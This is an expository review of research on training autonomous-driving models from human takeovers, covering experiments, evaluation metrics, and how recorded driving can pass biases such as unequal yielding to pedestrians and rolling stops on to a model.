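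Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, address late takeovers. An earlier method, Expert Intervention Learning, marks the situations just before a takeover as bad and all others as good. With a window of half a second, it would mark the car's approach from 15 metres to 10 as bad and the approach from 20 to 15 as good, although the car should have been braking throughout. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) argues that methods of this kind work well only if an expert intervenes consistently, which average drivers are unlikely to do.

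In Zhu and colleagues' model, the human adds up the car's errors over a recent period and takes over when the total exceeds a threshold, α. After a takeover, the human rates α from 1, for a minor mistake, to 4, for a takeover that came too late to prevent a crash. The late driver in the example might choose 2, meaning the car would otherwise have crashed within ten steps. The software then compares pairs of driving stretches. A stretch that ended in a takeover must have contained more error than one that did not, as long as the second had the same α or a lower one. From many such comparisons, the software learns a cost for each action, and the policy learns to avoid high-cost actions even where no human showed it what to do. In the example, the missing second would count as evidence against holding speed.

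In a simple motorway simulation with human experts, policies trained this way crashed or left the road in 34% of runs, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger and 100% for Expert Intervention Learning. They also drove slightly slower than the HG-DAgger policies. When the researchers replaced the experts' ratings with a rough guess, the failure rate rose to 58%. At a simulated junction the advantage was much smaller, 40% compared with 45% for HG-DAgger. Still, the motorway result suggests that asking the driver one extra question can reduce failures considerably.

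The rating is an imperfect guide to a driver's values because Zhu and colleagues use a high α both for a person who tolerates more error and for one who is distracted. Only the tolerant driver has accepted a risk to the pedestrian. This difference may not matter for avoiding crashes, because the car should brake earlier in both cases.

### Two drivers who brake at the same moment

The braking log fits at least two quite different people. Suppose that a driver brakes as soon as they have noticed the pedestrian and the needed braking has reached the most they are willing to accept. The distance at which they brake is then

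braking distance = the smaller of (distance at which they notice, speed² / (2 × accepted braking))

| | Late but cautious driver | Early but tolerant driver |
|---|---|---|
| Notices the pedestrian at | 10 m | 30 m |
| Accepts needed braking of up to | 2.5 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
| Would choose to brake at | 20 m | 10 m |
| Brakes at | 10 m | 10 m |

A car that detects pedestrians early need not copy the cautious driver's slow perception. It should brake at 20 metres if it is to act on that driver's values, or at 10 metres if it is to act on the tolerant driver's. Engineers cannot tell from the log which driver they are dealing with.

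Collecting more logs of the same kind will not help. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026), which is about inferring people's preferences from personal records, considers two possible people who would produce exactly the same records but prefer different actions. It proves that any method using only the records will choose wrongly at least half the time for at least one of them, however many records it has. The method must treat both people alike, so its chances of choosing correctly for each cannot add up to more than 100%.

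More varied logs can help, but only with an added assumption. At 5 metres per second, the tolerant driver would brake at 2.5 metres. The cautious driver would brake at 5 metres, provided they had noticed the pedestrian by then. Engineers could tell the two apart if they assumed that people who notice a pedestrian at 10 metres will notice one by 5 metres when driving at half the speed. If some people pay less attention when driving slowly, the two drivers could look the same again.

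Researchers have long known of a similar problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a person's aims from their behaviour, because many aims fit the same behaviour. Any behaviour even fits a person who cares about nothing, since every action is equally good to them. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who set out the problem in 2000, dealt with this by choosing the aim under which the expert's behaviour beats every alternative by a margin. This method produces a single answer but assumes that the expert acted well, so it would infer that the cautious driver likes braking late.

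*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) points out that behaviour may also fail to reveal how someone thinks the world works. One driver may give harm to a pedestrian a weight of 10 and think there is a 10% chance that the pedestrian will step off the kerb. Another may give the harm a weight of 2 and think the chance is 50%. The weight multiplied by the chance is 1 in both cases, so both drivers may slow down by the same amount, although the first cares five times as much about the pedestrian. If a model learned the second driver's weight and combined it with an accurate estimate of 10%, the car would slow down too little.

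Experiments can separate some of these explanations. If a simulator announced the pedestrian at 30 metres, the cautious driver would brake at 20 metres and the tolerant driver would still wait until 10. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about people who use AI systems. In its simplest model, watching a person's choices alone cannot reveal their bias, but well-chosen tests sometimes can. The paper relies on mathematics and simulations, and it says that tests on real people need randomised controls to rule out effects such as annoyance or distrust.

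A manufacturer could run such a test on the road without creating any new hazard for pedestrians. It could give a random half of its drivers an early notice that a pedestrian is ahead, without telling them to brake, and compare where the two groups take over. If drivers who get the notice take over earlier, at least some of the other group's delay probably came from not noticing the pedestrian in time, and engineers should not teach the car to treat that part of the delay as a tolerance for risk.

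## Training experiments with takeover data

Most published experiments on learning to drive from takeovers happen entirely in simulators, sometimes with a computer program replacing the human driver. Ren and colleagues trained on logs from production cars in three Chinese cities, so theirs is the strongest test so far of whether real takeovers can improve a car's driving.

### Real takeovers from Chinese cars

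After discarding logs with missing sensor data or broken paths, Ren and colleagues had 11,162 takeovers, or up to 186 hours of driving, by both ordinary drivers and professional testers. In the raw logs, 35.8% of takeovers concerned navigation, such as a car not following its route into a right turn. Another 33.5% concerned lane changes, and 22.3% concerned avoiding obstacles. The rest involved braking, traffic lights and other problems. As in the American and German road records, many of these takeovers probably concerned where the car was going rather than danger to anyone, although a bad lane change can be dangerous too. In one case where the danger was clearer, a street cleaner stepped into the car's path and the car did not move far enough to the side.

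Drivers often correct a car too late, so the researchers moved the corrections earlier. They took the car's recorded path from a moment 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5 seconds ahead and slid it back to the car's current position:

shifted position after s seconds = recorded position after (s + shift) seconds − recorded position after (shift) seconds

The late driver in the earlier braking log began to brake at 5 metres per second squared, 10 metres from the stopping point. With a one-second shift, the car brakes just as hard from 20 metres and stops 10 metres early. This is safe for the pedestrian but rougher than necessary, because braking at 2.5 metres per second squared would have been enough. With a two-second shift, the car slows from 10 to 5 metres per second instantly, which is impossible. Ren and colleagues replace a shifted path only if its starting speed is wrong by more than 5 metres per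 second or its heading by more than 30 degrees, so they would keep this one, whose speed is wrong by exactly 5. On bends, some shifted paths left the road.

The shifted corrections were therefore only candidates. The researchers added the 32 paths that the model had planned and three random variants of each, made by stretching or shrinking the path forwards and sideways. A path shrunk to 70% of its length describes a slower car, so the variants can include gentler braking. With the shifted corrections and the recorded path, there were 134 candidates at each moment.

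A separate neural network, the scorer, learned to rank the candidates. In normal driving and after takeovers, it learned to favour the candidate closest to the recorded path. In the six seconds before a takeover, it mainly learned to lower the recorded path's score relative to the alternatives. The driving model then trained on the recorded paths as usual, except that during those six seconds the best candidate replaced the recorded path if its score was more than 0.1 higher. This happened about a third of the time.

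The final test used 587 scenes rebuilt from takeovers that the researchers had kept out of training. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which each model passed the automated checks. "Direct imitation" means training on the recorded paths without changing them.

| Type of scene | Scenes | Deployed model | Direct imitation | Shifted and scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 86.9% | 84.9% | 92.7% |
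| Meeting oncoming traffic | 57 | 61.4% | 78.9% | 82.5% |
| Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | 49 | 40.8% | 38.8% | 51.0% |
| Junction | 189 | 67.7% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Left turn across oncoming traffic | 47 | 42.6% | 63.8% | 72.3% |
| All | 587 | 70.9% | 75.3% | 81.6% |

The new method succeeded in 479 scenes, compared with 442 for direct imitation and 416 for the deployed model. In one scene, a pedestrian entered the car's path. The deployed model braked at only about 2.5 metres per second squared and hit the pedestrian. The retrained model braked earlier and harder, reaching about 3.8 metres per second squared, and slowed almost to a stop.

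### When copying the driver makes a car worse

Direct imitation helped overall, but the model trained this way succeeded in five fewer cut-in scenes than the deployed model and in one fewer scene with an obstacle to pass. This fits the warning from Ren and colleagues about copying drivers who take over late or unnecessarily. The model could learn to carry on for a second towards a vehicle that cuts in if it copies a late takeover, or to give up on a wide enough gap beside a parked van if it copies an unnecessary one.

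Both explanations are plausible, but the losses are too small to confirm them. On cut-ins, the deployed model succeeded in 213 scenes and direct imitation in 208. Even if the two models differed on only five scenes, one model would do better on all five by chance about one time in 16. Three other methods also did worse on cut-ins than the deployed model, although they did not simply copy the driver. One replaced some of the recorded paths with the model's own best plans and succeeded in 208, another adjusted the recorded paths according to preset costs and succeeded in 200, and a third chose new paths by preset rules and succeeded in 211. Some of the loss may therefore come from retraining on this set of takeovers, whichever paths the model is trained to produce.

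The overall 37-scene advantage over direct imitation is much harder to attribute to chance in the choice of scenes. But results can also vary between training runs of the same model, and Ren and colleagues report only one figure for each method.

They also removed or changed parts of the method to see which ones mattered, using nearly the same scenes. With only the half-second shift, success was 75.3%. Adding the shifts of 1 and 1.5 seconds raised it to 75.9%, but adding those of 2 and 2.5 seconds raised it to 81.5%. This suggests that the useful corrections had to start well before people took over. Without the random variants, success fell to 73.2%, slightly below direct imitation. With five variants of each plan instead of three, it was 78.6%. The final settings were the best of those tried on these scenes, so the headline success rate may be a little too high.

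Another version assumed the human had been right all along and taught the scorer to prefer the recorded path to the model's plan before a takeover. It reached only 76.3%. Replacing the recorded path whenever any candidate scored higher, by any margin and at any time before a takeover, gave 79.4%. The best results came from distrusting the recorded path only in the last few seconds before a takeover.

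### A program in the driver's place

*TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) and *Learning from Mistakes* both collected takeovers in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. In both experiments the expert was PDM-Lite, a program that follows hand-written rules and reads the exact position and speed of every road user from the simulator instead of using cameras. None of the takeovers were by a human. The experiments can show how well a model learns from a consistent and fully informed expert, but any values the model learns are those of PDM-Lite's programmers.

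In TakeAD, PDM-Lite runs in the background while the model drives. It takes control for two seconds if it predicts a collision or its steering differs too much from the model's. Liu and colleagues first trained the model to copy PDM-Lite's actions, then trained it to prefer them to its own, and repeated the process with the improved model. They tested it on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 difficult routes in CARLA. The success rate, the share of routes that the car finished on time without any violation, rose from 25.4% to 40.8%.

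Both kinds of training contributed. After one round, copying alone gave a success rate of 29.8%, preference learning alone gave 33.2%, and the two together gave 34.9%. The improvement stopped after the fourth round. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the underlying model, which could detect a traffic light but not tell whether it was red. More takeovers could not teach that model to respond to the light's color.

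TakeVLA, the model in *Learning from Mistakes*, generates a sentence describing its intended action before it chooses a path. Logs contain no correct action for the moments before a takeover, so the researchers labelled the last second before each takeover with a sentence, such as an instruction to stop now to avoid a collision. The model had already learned to connect such sentences with actions, so it could learn to react earlier without an example of correct braking. Adding these labels raised the average time-to-collision from 7.53 to 7.99 seconds. After three rounds of the full training, the success rate on Bench2Drive had risen from 64.8% to 73.7%.

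Writing these sentences requires knowing why the expert took over. PDM-Lite took over for one of three reasons: the model had failed to slow down behind another vehicle, it was within a second of a collision, or it was stuck in dense traffic. The researchers had programmed these conditions, so they knew the reason for every takeover. A log of human takeovers does not include the reasons, and a wrong guess would teach the model a false explanation of its mistake.

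TakeVLA also did best when only a fifth of its training examples came from takeovers, and worst when all of them did, probably because it began to lose what it had learned from ordinary driving. Basl and Behrends had imagined a similar conflict, in which training on rare dilemmas makes a car worse at everything else. The TakeVLA researchers avoided this by drawing the other four-fifths of the examples from ordinary driving.

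### People in driving simulators

Human drivers have also taught models in simulators. In *Toward Human-in-the-loop AI*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2023) had people guide a model in real time while it learned to drive by trial and error. The guidance improved the model's training and performance, and the people needed no particular expertise. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a CARLA dataset with human driving actions to test a system that corrects a model's policy as it drives.

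Fang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *CoReVLA*, let a model drive in a simulator until it crashed or got stuck, then replayed the scene with a safety driver wearing a virtual-reality headset. The driver supervised the model and took over when the situation became dangerous. The researchers recorded the driver's gaze and actions, and what the model had been about to do. They then used Direct Preference Optimization to train the model to favour the human's action over its own.

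The success rate rose from 20% to 50% on Dev10, a small subset of Bench2Drive. If Dev10 consists of ten routes, each driven once, the improvement is only three routes. Fang and colleagues also compare their model with several others whose scores do not come from Dev10, so its lead over them is uncertain.

In one of the researchers' examples, a pedestrian suddenly stepped out from bushes beside the road. The original model had detected nothing in its way, so it sped up and hit the pedestrian. The safety driver supervising the same scene slowed down at the bushes and watched the roadside before anyone was visible. After training, the model also slowed down in a Bench2Drive scene where a stopped vehicle blocked its view and a pedestrian ran out from in front of that vehicle. The driver had accepted a small delay to protect someone who might not have been there, and the model seems to have learned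 to do the same in a different scene. Of all the results in these experiments, this comes closest to showing a model learning a choice about risk from a human takeover, but it is a single example that the researchers selected.

Fang and colleagues think that the drivers' caution made the model more cautious in general, and that this explains why some competing models drive faster and more smoothly. Their figures only partly fit this explanation, since the model's score for speed relative to the surrounding traffic rose from 91 to 145 after training on takeovers. The increase could come from getting stuck less often, so the model may still have become more careful near hazards, but a single average for the whole route cannot show this.

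Cai and colleagues recruited five university students with driving licences and experience of video games. The students practised until they had completed ten successful runs in a row, then supervised a model with a gamepad while the screen showed where the car would go in the next second. After 10,000 steps of training, 2,900 of which the human controlled, the model succeeded in 76% of test drives. The best competing method reached 46%, and the human drivers reached 95%. The whole session took 12 minutes. In other tests, a trained network stood in for the human, and the model's success rate came within three percentage points of that network's.

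The instructions told the students to put safety first and then guide the car towards their personal driving preferences, so the researchers could have tested directly whether takeovers pass on values. For instance, they could have checked whether a student who keeps a long distance from other vehicles ends up with a model that does the same. But they mainly measured whether the car arrived, how far it got and how much help it needed. They also say that their model's driving fits human preferences better than a competitor's, citing smoother steering and steadier speeds on one map. Most passengers want a smooth ride, so smoothness is weak evidence that a model has learned one person's preferences rather than another's.

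### Takeovers without a visible cause

A company that trains on real logs has to decide how to handle takeovers that weren't caused by the car's mistakes. Cao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Driving Policy Continual Learning With One-Shot Disengagement Case*, proposed a model that improves itself after a single disengagement. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRARL*, extended this idea and added a filter. They analysed 2,843 disengagements of robotaxis in Beijing and Guangzhou and rebuilt representative ones in the CARLA simulator.

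The software checks whether another road user did something unexpected. For each road user, a prediction model based on the policy's past experience generates 1,000 guesses of where that user will be a second later. If the real position has a probability below 0.01% under these guesses, the software treats the behaviour as the cause of the takeover and begins training from the moment the behaviour started. If everyone behaved as predicted, it classifies the takeover as casual and discards it.

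Starting from the right moment greatly reduced collisions. When a pedestrian or cyclist rushed across the road, the resulting policy never collided and completed 82% of the tests, while a policy trained on plain replays of the logs collided in 45%. When a vehicle cut in after overtaking, the collision rates were 6% and 42%, respectively. Starting at a random moment produced an overly cautious policy, which hit someone in 12% of the pedestrian and cyclist cases and got stuck in another 39%. Starting at the takeover hardly helped, because the policy had usually made its mistake by then.

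The filter is less convincing. Zhou and colleagues tested it on 2,400 moments of normal driving instead of real casual takeovers, and the software correctly found no cause in 92.5% of them. It also found no cause in 94.7% of 600 moments in which a program, acting as the driver, stopped for rubbish on the road that the car had overlooked. These tests show that the filter seldom finds a false cause when other road users behave normally, but they do not show that a takeover is unimportant when no road user is behaving unusually.

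Suppose a safety driver takes over because the car is about to pass a cyclist with 80 centimetres to spare. The cyclist is riding straight ahead, just as the software predicted, so the filter discards the takeover. But the car is at fault, and the correction is direct evidence of how much room the driver thinks a cyclist should have. A company that used this filter would keep the takeovers in which someone else behaved oddly and discard many of those in which the driver objected to how the car was treating people. It would do better to save the discarded cases separately and ask the drivers about a sample of them.

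### What companies do with the logs

Several of these experiments have links to manufacturers. The production cars that Ren and colleagues used record takeovers automatically, and their paper lists a contact address at Changan, a Chinese carmaker. Employees of a Changan subsidiary worked on TakeAD, and employees of Xiaomi's electric-car division worked on TakeVLA. Ren and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could send retrained models to customers' cars over the air, and stress that their method needs no extra manual labelling. However, their results come from simulation, so they do not show how a retrained car behaves on the road.

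*DTCCL* (2025) describes a system for automated buses that updates the driving policy after disengagements without human supervision. Its planning was 48.6% better than that of a policy retrained directly on the same kind of cases. Automation makes updates easier, but it also removes the person who might notice if the buses began to pass cyclists more closely.

The robotaxi company Motional says its system improves automatically with every mile its cars drive and gives particular weight to rare situations. This is the company's description of its own product, and it is about driving data in general rather than takeovers.

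Ren and colleagues also discuss *World Engine* (2026), which uses logs from a fleet of cars to generate dangerous encounters for training and reports improvements in tests on real roads. They class it with methods that use takeovers to find difficult scenes but learn mainly from simulated rewards or generated examples instead of the human's correction. The drivers therefore determine which scenes the car practises, while the engineers decide what counts as doing well. Ren and colleagues cite *Human-guided continual learning for multifaceted improvement of self-driving vehicles*, a 2026 paper in Nature Communications, for the broader idea that takeovers give a model feedback on its own driving.

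### What counts as success

The table compares the six main experiments. The baseline is the same model before training on takeovers, except that Cai and colleagues use the best competing method and Zhou and colleagues use a policy trained on plain replays.

| Study | Who took over | Test | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Drivers and testers on real roads | 587 rebuilt takeover scenes | 70.9% | 81.6% |
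| Liu and colleagues | Rule-based program | 220 CARLA routes | 25.4% | 40.8% |
| *Learning from Mistakes* | The same program | 220 CARLA routes | 64.8% | 73.7% |
| Fang and colleagues | Safety driver with a headset | Small subset of the CARLA routes | 20% | 50% |
| Cai and colleagues | Students with a gamepad | New roads in a simpler simulator | 46% | 76% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Robotaxi drivers | Rebuilt crossings; rebuilt cut-ins | 55%; 58% | 82%; 81% |

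Every method beat its baseline, in different simulators and with different experts. This is good evidence that takeovers can teach a model to complete more drives without crashing. The percentages are not comparable across rows because the tests differ in difficulty and in what they measure.

Collision checks can reward hesitation. Ren and colleagues do not list progress among their checks, so a car that stopped behind every obstacle and waited could score well. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by counting a stuck car as a failure, and so found that one of their comparison policies was too cautious.

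Combined scores have the opposite weakness. Bench2Drive's driving score combines how much of the route a car completes with how well it avoids infractions, so it can rise even when the car breaks more rules. In TakeAD, Liu and colleagues added a rule that presses the accelerator for a second if the car has not moved for 2.5 seconds and no vehicle is ahead. Before any training on takeovers, this rule raised the share of the route completed from 77% to 91% but lowered the infraction score, where higher is better, from 0.77 to 0.67. The driving score still rose from 56.3 to 61.8 because the car got further. The score also does not record who was near the car when it set off.

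*Learning from Mistakes* also reports average time-to-collision, which at least measures danger when nothing goes wrong. But the average can be high even when one person is in great danger. If a car stays ten seconds from each of nine vehicles and one second from a cyclist, its average is 9.1 seconds. A car that stays nine seconds from all ten has a lower average, although it is far safer for the cyclist. The measure also covers only road users ahead of the car, so it leaves out a cyclist once the car draws alongside, when a close pass is most dangerous.

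### What replayed traffic hides

In the scenes that Ren and colleagues rebuilt, the other road users only repeat their recorded movements, so the test can penalise a car that has learned to brake earlier. For example, if a car travelling at 15 metres per second starts the same stop one second sooner, it comes to rest 15 metres before the point where it stopped in the recording. A vehicle that stopped 10 metres behind the car in the recording would now hit it, whereas a real driver would have seen the brake lights. Replay may therefore underestimate the benefit of early braking in some scenes.

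Replay can also make a car's driving look more considerate than it is, because it leaves out how other road users would react to the new model. Those reactions are part of the burden that one road user puts on another. A pedestrian who hurried out of the way in the recording will do so again in the replay, even if the new model approaches faster. The car then passes the collision check, and the result does not show that it relied on the pedestrian to hurry. Replay also cannot show whether a car passing an obstacle would have forced an oncoming driver to brake.

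TakeVLA's reinforcement training also used replayed traffic, although its final tests took place in CARLA. In some of Zhou and colleagues' training runs, the person or vehicle that caused the takeover repeated its recorded behaviour, and in others it reacted to the car. This gave the policy more variety, but the reactions came from simple behavioural models and may not match what a frightened pedestrian would do.

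*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) describes a further gap in recorded data. A driving world model predicts how a scene will continue, so that engineers can test a plan without a real car. Such models learn mostly from encounters that ended safely, because real crashes are rare, so they may predict that a dangerous plan will turn out well. Takeover logs contain more dangerous situations than ordinary driving logs, but they have the same bias because the human usually prevented the crash. To test their own world model on dangerous situations, the researchers recorded staged pedestrian crossings with real sensors.

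### Whose risk the training reduced

None of the six experiments measured how the car divided risk between its occupants and other people. Zhou and colleagues came closest, because they happened to test encounters with pedestrians and cyclists separately from encounters with vehicles. They could therefore report that the policy stopped hitting pedestrians and cyclists. But they did not estimate each person's risk or check whether the car protected one person by endangering another.

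Some of the training signals could not have taught a model to distinguish more harmful collisions from less harmful ones. In TakeVLA's reinforcement training, the model loses points for every metre it strays from the path of the expert, PDM-Lite, and 30 points at each moment when it overlaps with another road user. The penalty is the same for a child as for a lorry, and does not depend on the speed of the collision. Between two collisions of equal duration, the reward favours the one closer to the expert's path. The scorer that Ren and colleagues trained also has no term for the risk to anyone. It was trained on what drivers did and when they took over, so any caution around cyclists must come from the drivers' habits.

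A higher success rate is even compatible with more harm to people outside the car. In the Chinese experiment, the deployed model failed in 171 scenes and the retrained one in 108. If pedestrians or cyclists were the victims in 20 of the first group and 30 of the second, and the other failures involved kerbs and vehicles, the success rate would still be the one Ren and colleagues report, but the retrained car would be worse for pedestrians and cyclists. There is no sign that this happened, and the pedestrian scene described above suggests the opposite. To check, engineers would only have to divide the moving objects by type, because the automated checks already distinguish them from fixed obstacles and kerbs.

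Geisslinger and colleagues built a planner that distributes risk among road users, using formulas that estimate the risk to each of them along a path. Engineers could learn more from the scenes in which nobody crashed by applying these formulas to a driving model's paths before and after training. The 49 scenes with an obstacle and oncoming traffic would be a good place to start, because a car that gives more room to a person beside the obstacle has to move closer to the oncoming driver. Unlike the success rate, the estimates would show if the retrained car halved the risk to its own occupants but left the risk to the person beside the obstacle unchanged.

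## Which values recorded driving passes on to a model

A driving model without an explicit standard for sharing risk has to learn one from the people it imitates. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, considers this an advantage. In a post quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, he writes that cars constantly face "mini-trolley problems", such as whether to drive through a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. He believes training on human data teaches cars "values that are aligned with what humans value". In the same post, reproduced in *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, he argues that human values are easier to learn from data than to codify.

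But people do not always drive according to their values. Researchers have observed how drivers treat pedestrians who want to cross the road, and Tesla has counted how many drivers stop at stop signs. Both found habits that a model could copy, including some that are hard to defend.

### Who drivers stop for

In *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2014) had three Black and three White men take turns crossing a one-way street in Portland, Oregon, at a marked crosswalk without traffic lights. The men were all in their twenties, had a similar height and build, and wore identical grey shirts and khaki trousers. Each man stepped to the kerb, faced the traffic and waited until a driver stopped. Observers out of the drivers' sight counted the cars that went past.

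On average, 2.02 cars passed a Black pedestrian before one stopped, compared with 0.98 for a White pedestrian. The average wait was 9.79 seconds for Black pedestrians and 7.40 for White ones. The first driver stopped in 48.8% of the Black men's crossings and 55.6% of the White men's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the overall gap came from the drivers behind, and Goddard and colleagues suggest they may have been copying the car in front.

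Oregon law requires drivers to stop only once a pedestrian has stepped into the road, so the experiment measured courtesy rather than obedience to the law. Only six men made the 88 crossings, but the statistical tests treated each crossing as independent. If one of the Black men tended to stand slightly further back than the others, his crossings alone could have created part of the difference.

The same team then ran a larger experiment at one junction on another Portland street, before and after the city painted stripes and a stop line and put up signs (Kahn, McMahon and colleagues, 2017, *Racial Bias in Drivers' Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*). They recruited new pedestrians for each phase, this time including women.

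| | Before the markings | After the markings |
|---|---|---|
| Crossings | 319 | 409 |
| Any driver stopped | 18.8% | 96.8% |
| First driver stopped | 2.8% | 55% |

Before the city added the markings, so few drivers stopped that the rate could differ little by race. Afterwards, the first driver stopped in 59% of crossings by White pedestrians and 49% of crossings by Black pedestrians. Drivers who stopped also left Black pedestrians less room, with 70% going past the stop line, compared with 46% for White pedestrians.

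This time, however, Black pedestrians did not wait longer, and only one Black woman took part in the second phase. Both experiments found that drivers treated Black pedestrians worse, but in different ways, so neither gives a reliable estimate of the effect's size.

Courtney Coughenour and colleagues looked for the same bias in Las Vegas in *Examining racial bias as a potential factor in pedestrian crashes* (2017). They had one Black woman and one White woman cross wide roads in a high-income and a low-income neighbourhood. The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *UNLV Study Finds That Motorists Are Less Likely to Yield* (2017) reports that 20.6% of drivers did not yield to the Black woman in the crosswalk, compared with 2.9% for the White woman. At the high-income crosswalk, significantly more cars drove through when the Black woman was already in their half of the road than when the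 White woman was. Driving through at that point is more dangerous than leaving someone to wait at the kerb. Denning's *The Role of Race—and Brain Science—in Pedestrian Fatalities* reports no significant difference by race at the low-income crosswalk. With only one woman of each race, the experiment cannot separate the effect of race from that of other differences between them, such as how fast they walked.

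*Estimated Car Cost as a Predictor of Driver Yielding Behaviors for Pedestrians* (Coughenour, Abelar and colleagues, 2020), a later study of 461 cars, found that drivers yielded to White pedestrians 31.2% of the time and to other pedestrians 24.8% of the time. The abstract does not state whether this difference was statistically significant. It does report a statistically significant 3% drop in the odds of yielding for each extra $1,000 in the price of a car. At that rate, if the drivers of one car model yield 28% of the time, the drivers of a model that costs $20,000 more will yield about 17% of the time. A manufacturer of expensive cars that learns from its own customers may therefore learn from drivers who yield less often than most.

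None of the researchers who trained models on takeovers checked whether the models had learned such differences. A model that plans directly from camera images could learn them without any engineer intending it, because the images show what pedestrians look like. Elluswamy (2026), in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, warns that a network with so much input can learn "all kinds of spurious correlations". A model might also learn from the surroundings alone to yield less on streets that look expensive. In Las Vegas, the first driver in the nearest lane yielded to a woman at the kerb 51.5% of the time in the high-income neighbourhood and 70.7% of the time in the low-income one.

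Copying can also make a difference larger. Ren and colleagues' model always follows the path it scores highest. If such a model learned the second set of Portland rates exactly and could only stop or drive on, it would give stopping a score of 59% for a White pedestrian and 49% for a Black pedestrian. It would therefore stop for every White pedestrian and no Black pedestrian, turning a gap of ten percentage points among drivers into a gap of 100. Real models choose among many paths and may not respond to race at all, but the same thing can happen with any habit on which drivers are almost evenly split.

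Unequal treatment can also begin before the car plans anything. In The Wall Street Journal's *How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices* (2024), the philosopher Peter Singer points out that some AI systems detect dark-skinned pedestrians less reliably because of biases in the training data and cameras. Training a car on better examples of yielding would not help a pedestrian it fails to detect.

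### Stop signs, speed limits and local habits

In October 2020, Tesla gave some of its customers a "rolling stop" function. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted to the US road safety regulator, the function let a car drive through a junction with stop signs on every approach at up to 5.6 mph without stopping. It worked only if the driver had switched it on, visibility was good, every road had a speed limit of 30 mph or less, and the software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla met the regulator twice in January 2022 and then recalled 53,822 cars to disable the function. The company knew of no crashes, and Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs* (2022) quotes its chief executive, Elon Musk, as saying "there were no safety issues".

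Tesla's engineers had chosen the conditions for that function, but later software could learn the habit from people. Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*, describes a demonstration of a version trained on videos of human driving. Elluswamy, who was in the car, said that according to Tesla's data only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs. Musk said that Tesla had artificially trained the car to obey them because regulators insisted. Even so, at one stop sign the car slowed down and drove over the painted line without stopping.

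The 0.5% figure depends on how slowly a car has to be moving to count as stopped, which Kothari does not report. If it is roughly right, a model that faithfully copied human driving would break the law at nearly every stop sign. How much harm this would do is less clear. At 5.6 mph, or 2.5 metres per second, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops in less than half a metre, plus the distance it covers while reacting. A rolling stop endangers nobody when no one is near the junction, but it puts at risk anyone the software has missed, such as a child behind a parked van. A full stop delays the occupants by a second or two and gives the sensors that much longer to detect the child.

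A model can learn to speed from takeovers in a similar way, because drivers like those in Schwager and colleagues' study often intervene to exceed the limit. Fortune (2023) reported that Tesla recalled 362,758 cars that year, partly because the software might "respond insufficiently" to changing speed limits. The recall does not show whether the software had learned this behavior from people.

Driving habits also vary by place. *Vehicle yielding probability estimation model at unsignalized midblock crosswalks in Shanghai, China* reviews earlier research in which many drivers failed to yield at marked crosswalks, especially to small groups, and some accelerated to discourage people from crossing. A model that learned from such drivers might do the same. San Diego State University's *A new way to teach AI cultural values* (2026) describes research outside driving in which AI systems learned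 culturally influenced values by observation. Ren and colleagues do not report how the Chinese drivers in their logs treated people at crosswalks.

Other drivers' habits can affect a car even when its engineers know the law. Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist in San Francisco, filmed more than a dozen Waymo cars that failed to yield to him at a marked crosswalk in one week, according to Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk*. Waymo said its cars look for signs that a pedestrian intends to cross, and might not stop if the cars next to them do not yield, according to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*. Fowler replied that California law requires cars to stop for anyone in a crosswalk.

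The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) quotes a passenger who is happy with how Waymo's cars now get around the city, although they sometimes pass other cars very closely. A man who encountered one at a crosswalk preferred the cars when they followed traffic laws strictly. These are only two opinions, but assertive driving benefits the passenger while exposing the pedestrian to most of the risk.

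### Objections that never reach the log

A driver who dislikes what the car is doing can take over, but a pedestrian at the kerb or a cyclist beside the car cannot, so their objections are recorded only if the driver shares them. Sometimes the driver does, as in a case Elluswamy shows in which a Tesla drove rather close to someone walking a dog and the driver intervened. Tesla rebuilt the scene in a simulator and found that a newer model moved away from the pedestrian.

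A takeover of this kind depends on two things:

chance of a takeover = chance that the driver notices the risk × chance that a driver who notices it takes over

Suppose a fleet of cars brakes too harshly 1,000 times and passes a cyclist too closely 1,000 times. Every driver feels the harsh braking, and a fifth of them take over. Only 30% of drivers notice the close passes, and a tenth of those take over. The logs will contain 200 takeovers for harsh braking and 30 for close passes, so training on them would mostly make the ride more comfortable, even if the close passes were more dangerous.

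Even an attentive driver is unlikely to correct a car for doing what they would have done themselves, so takeovers usually don't record a bias that the driver and the car share. If only the driver has the bias, takeovers can pass it on to the car. For example, a car might always stop at the second Portland crosswalk, while its drivers would have stopped for 59% of White pedestrians and 49% of Black ones. If one in ten of the drivers who would have carried on pressed the accelerator, 1,000 encounters with each group would give the car 41 corrections against stopping for White pedestrians and 51 against stopping for Black ones.

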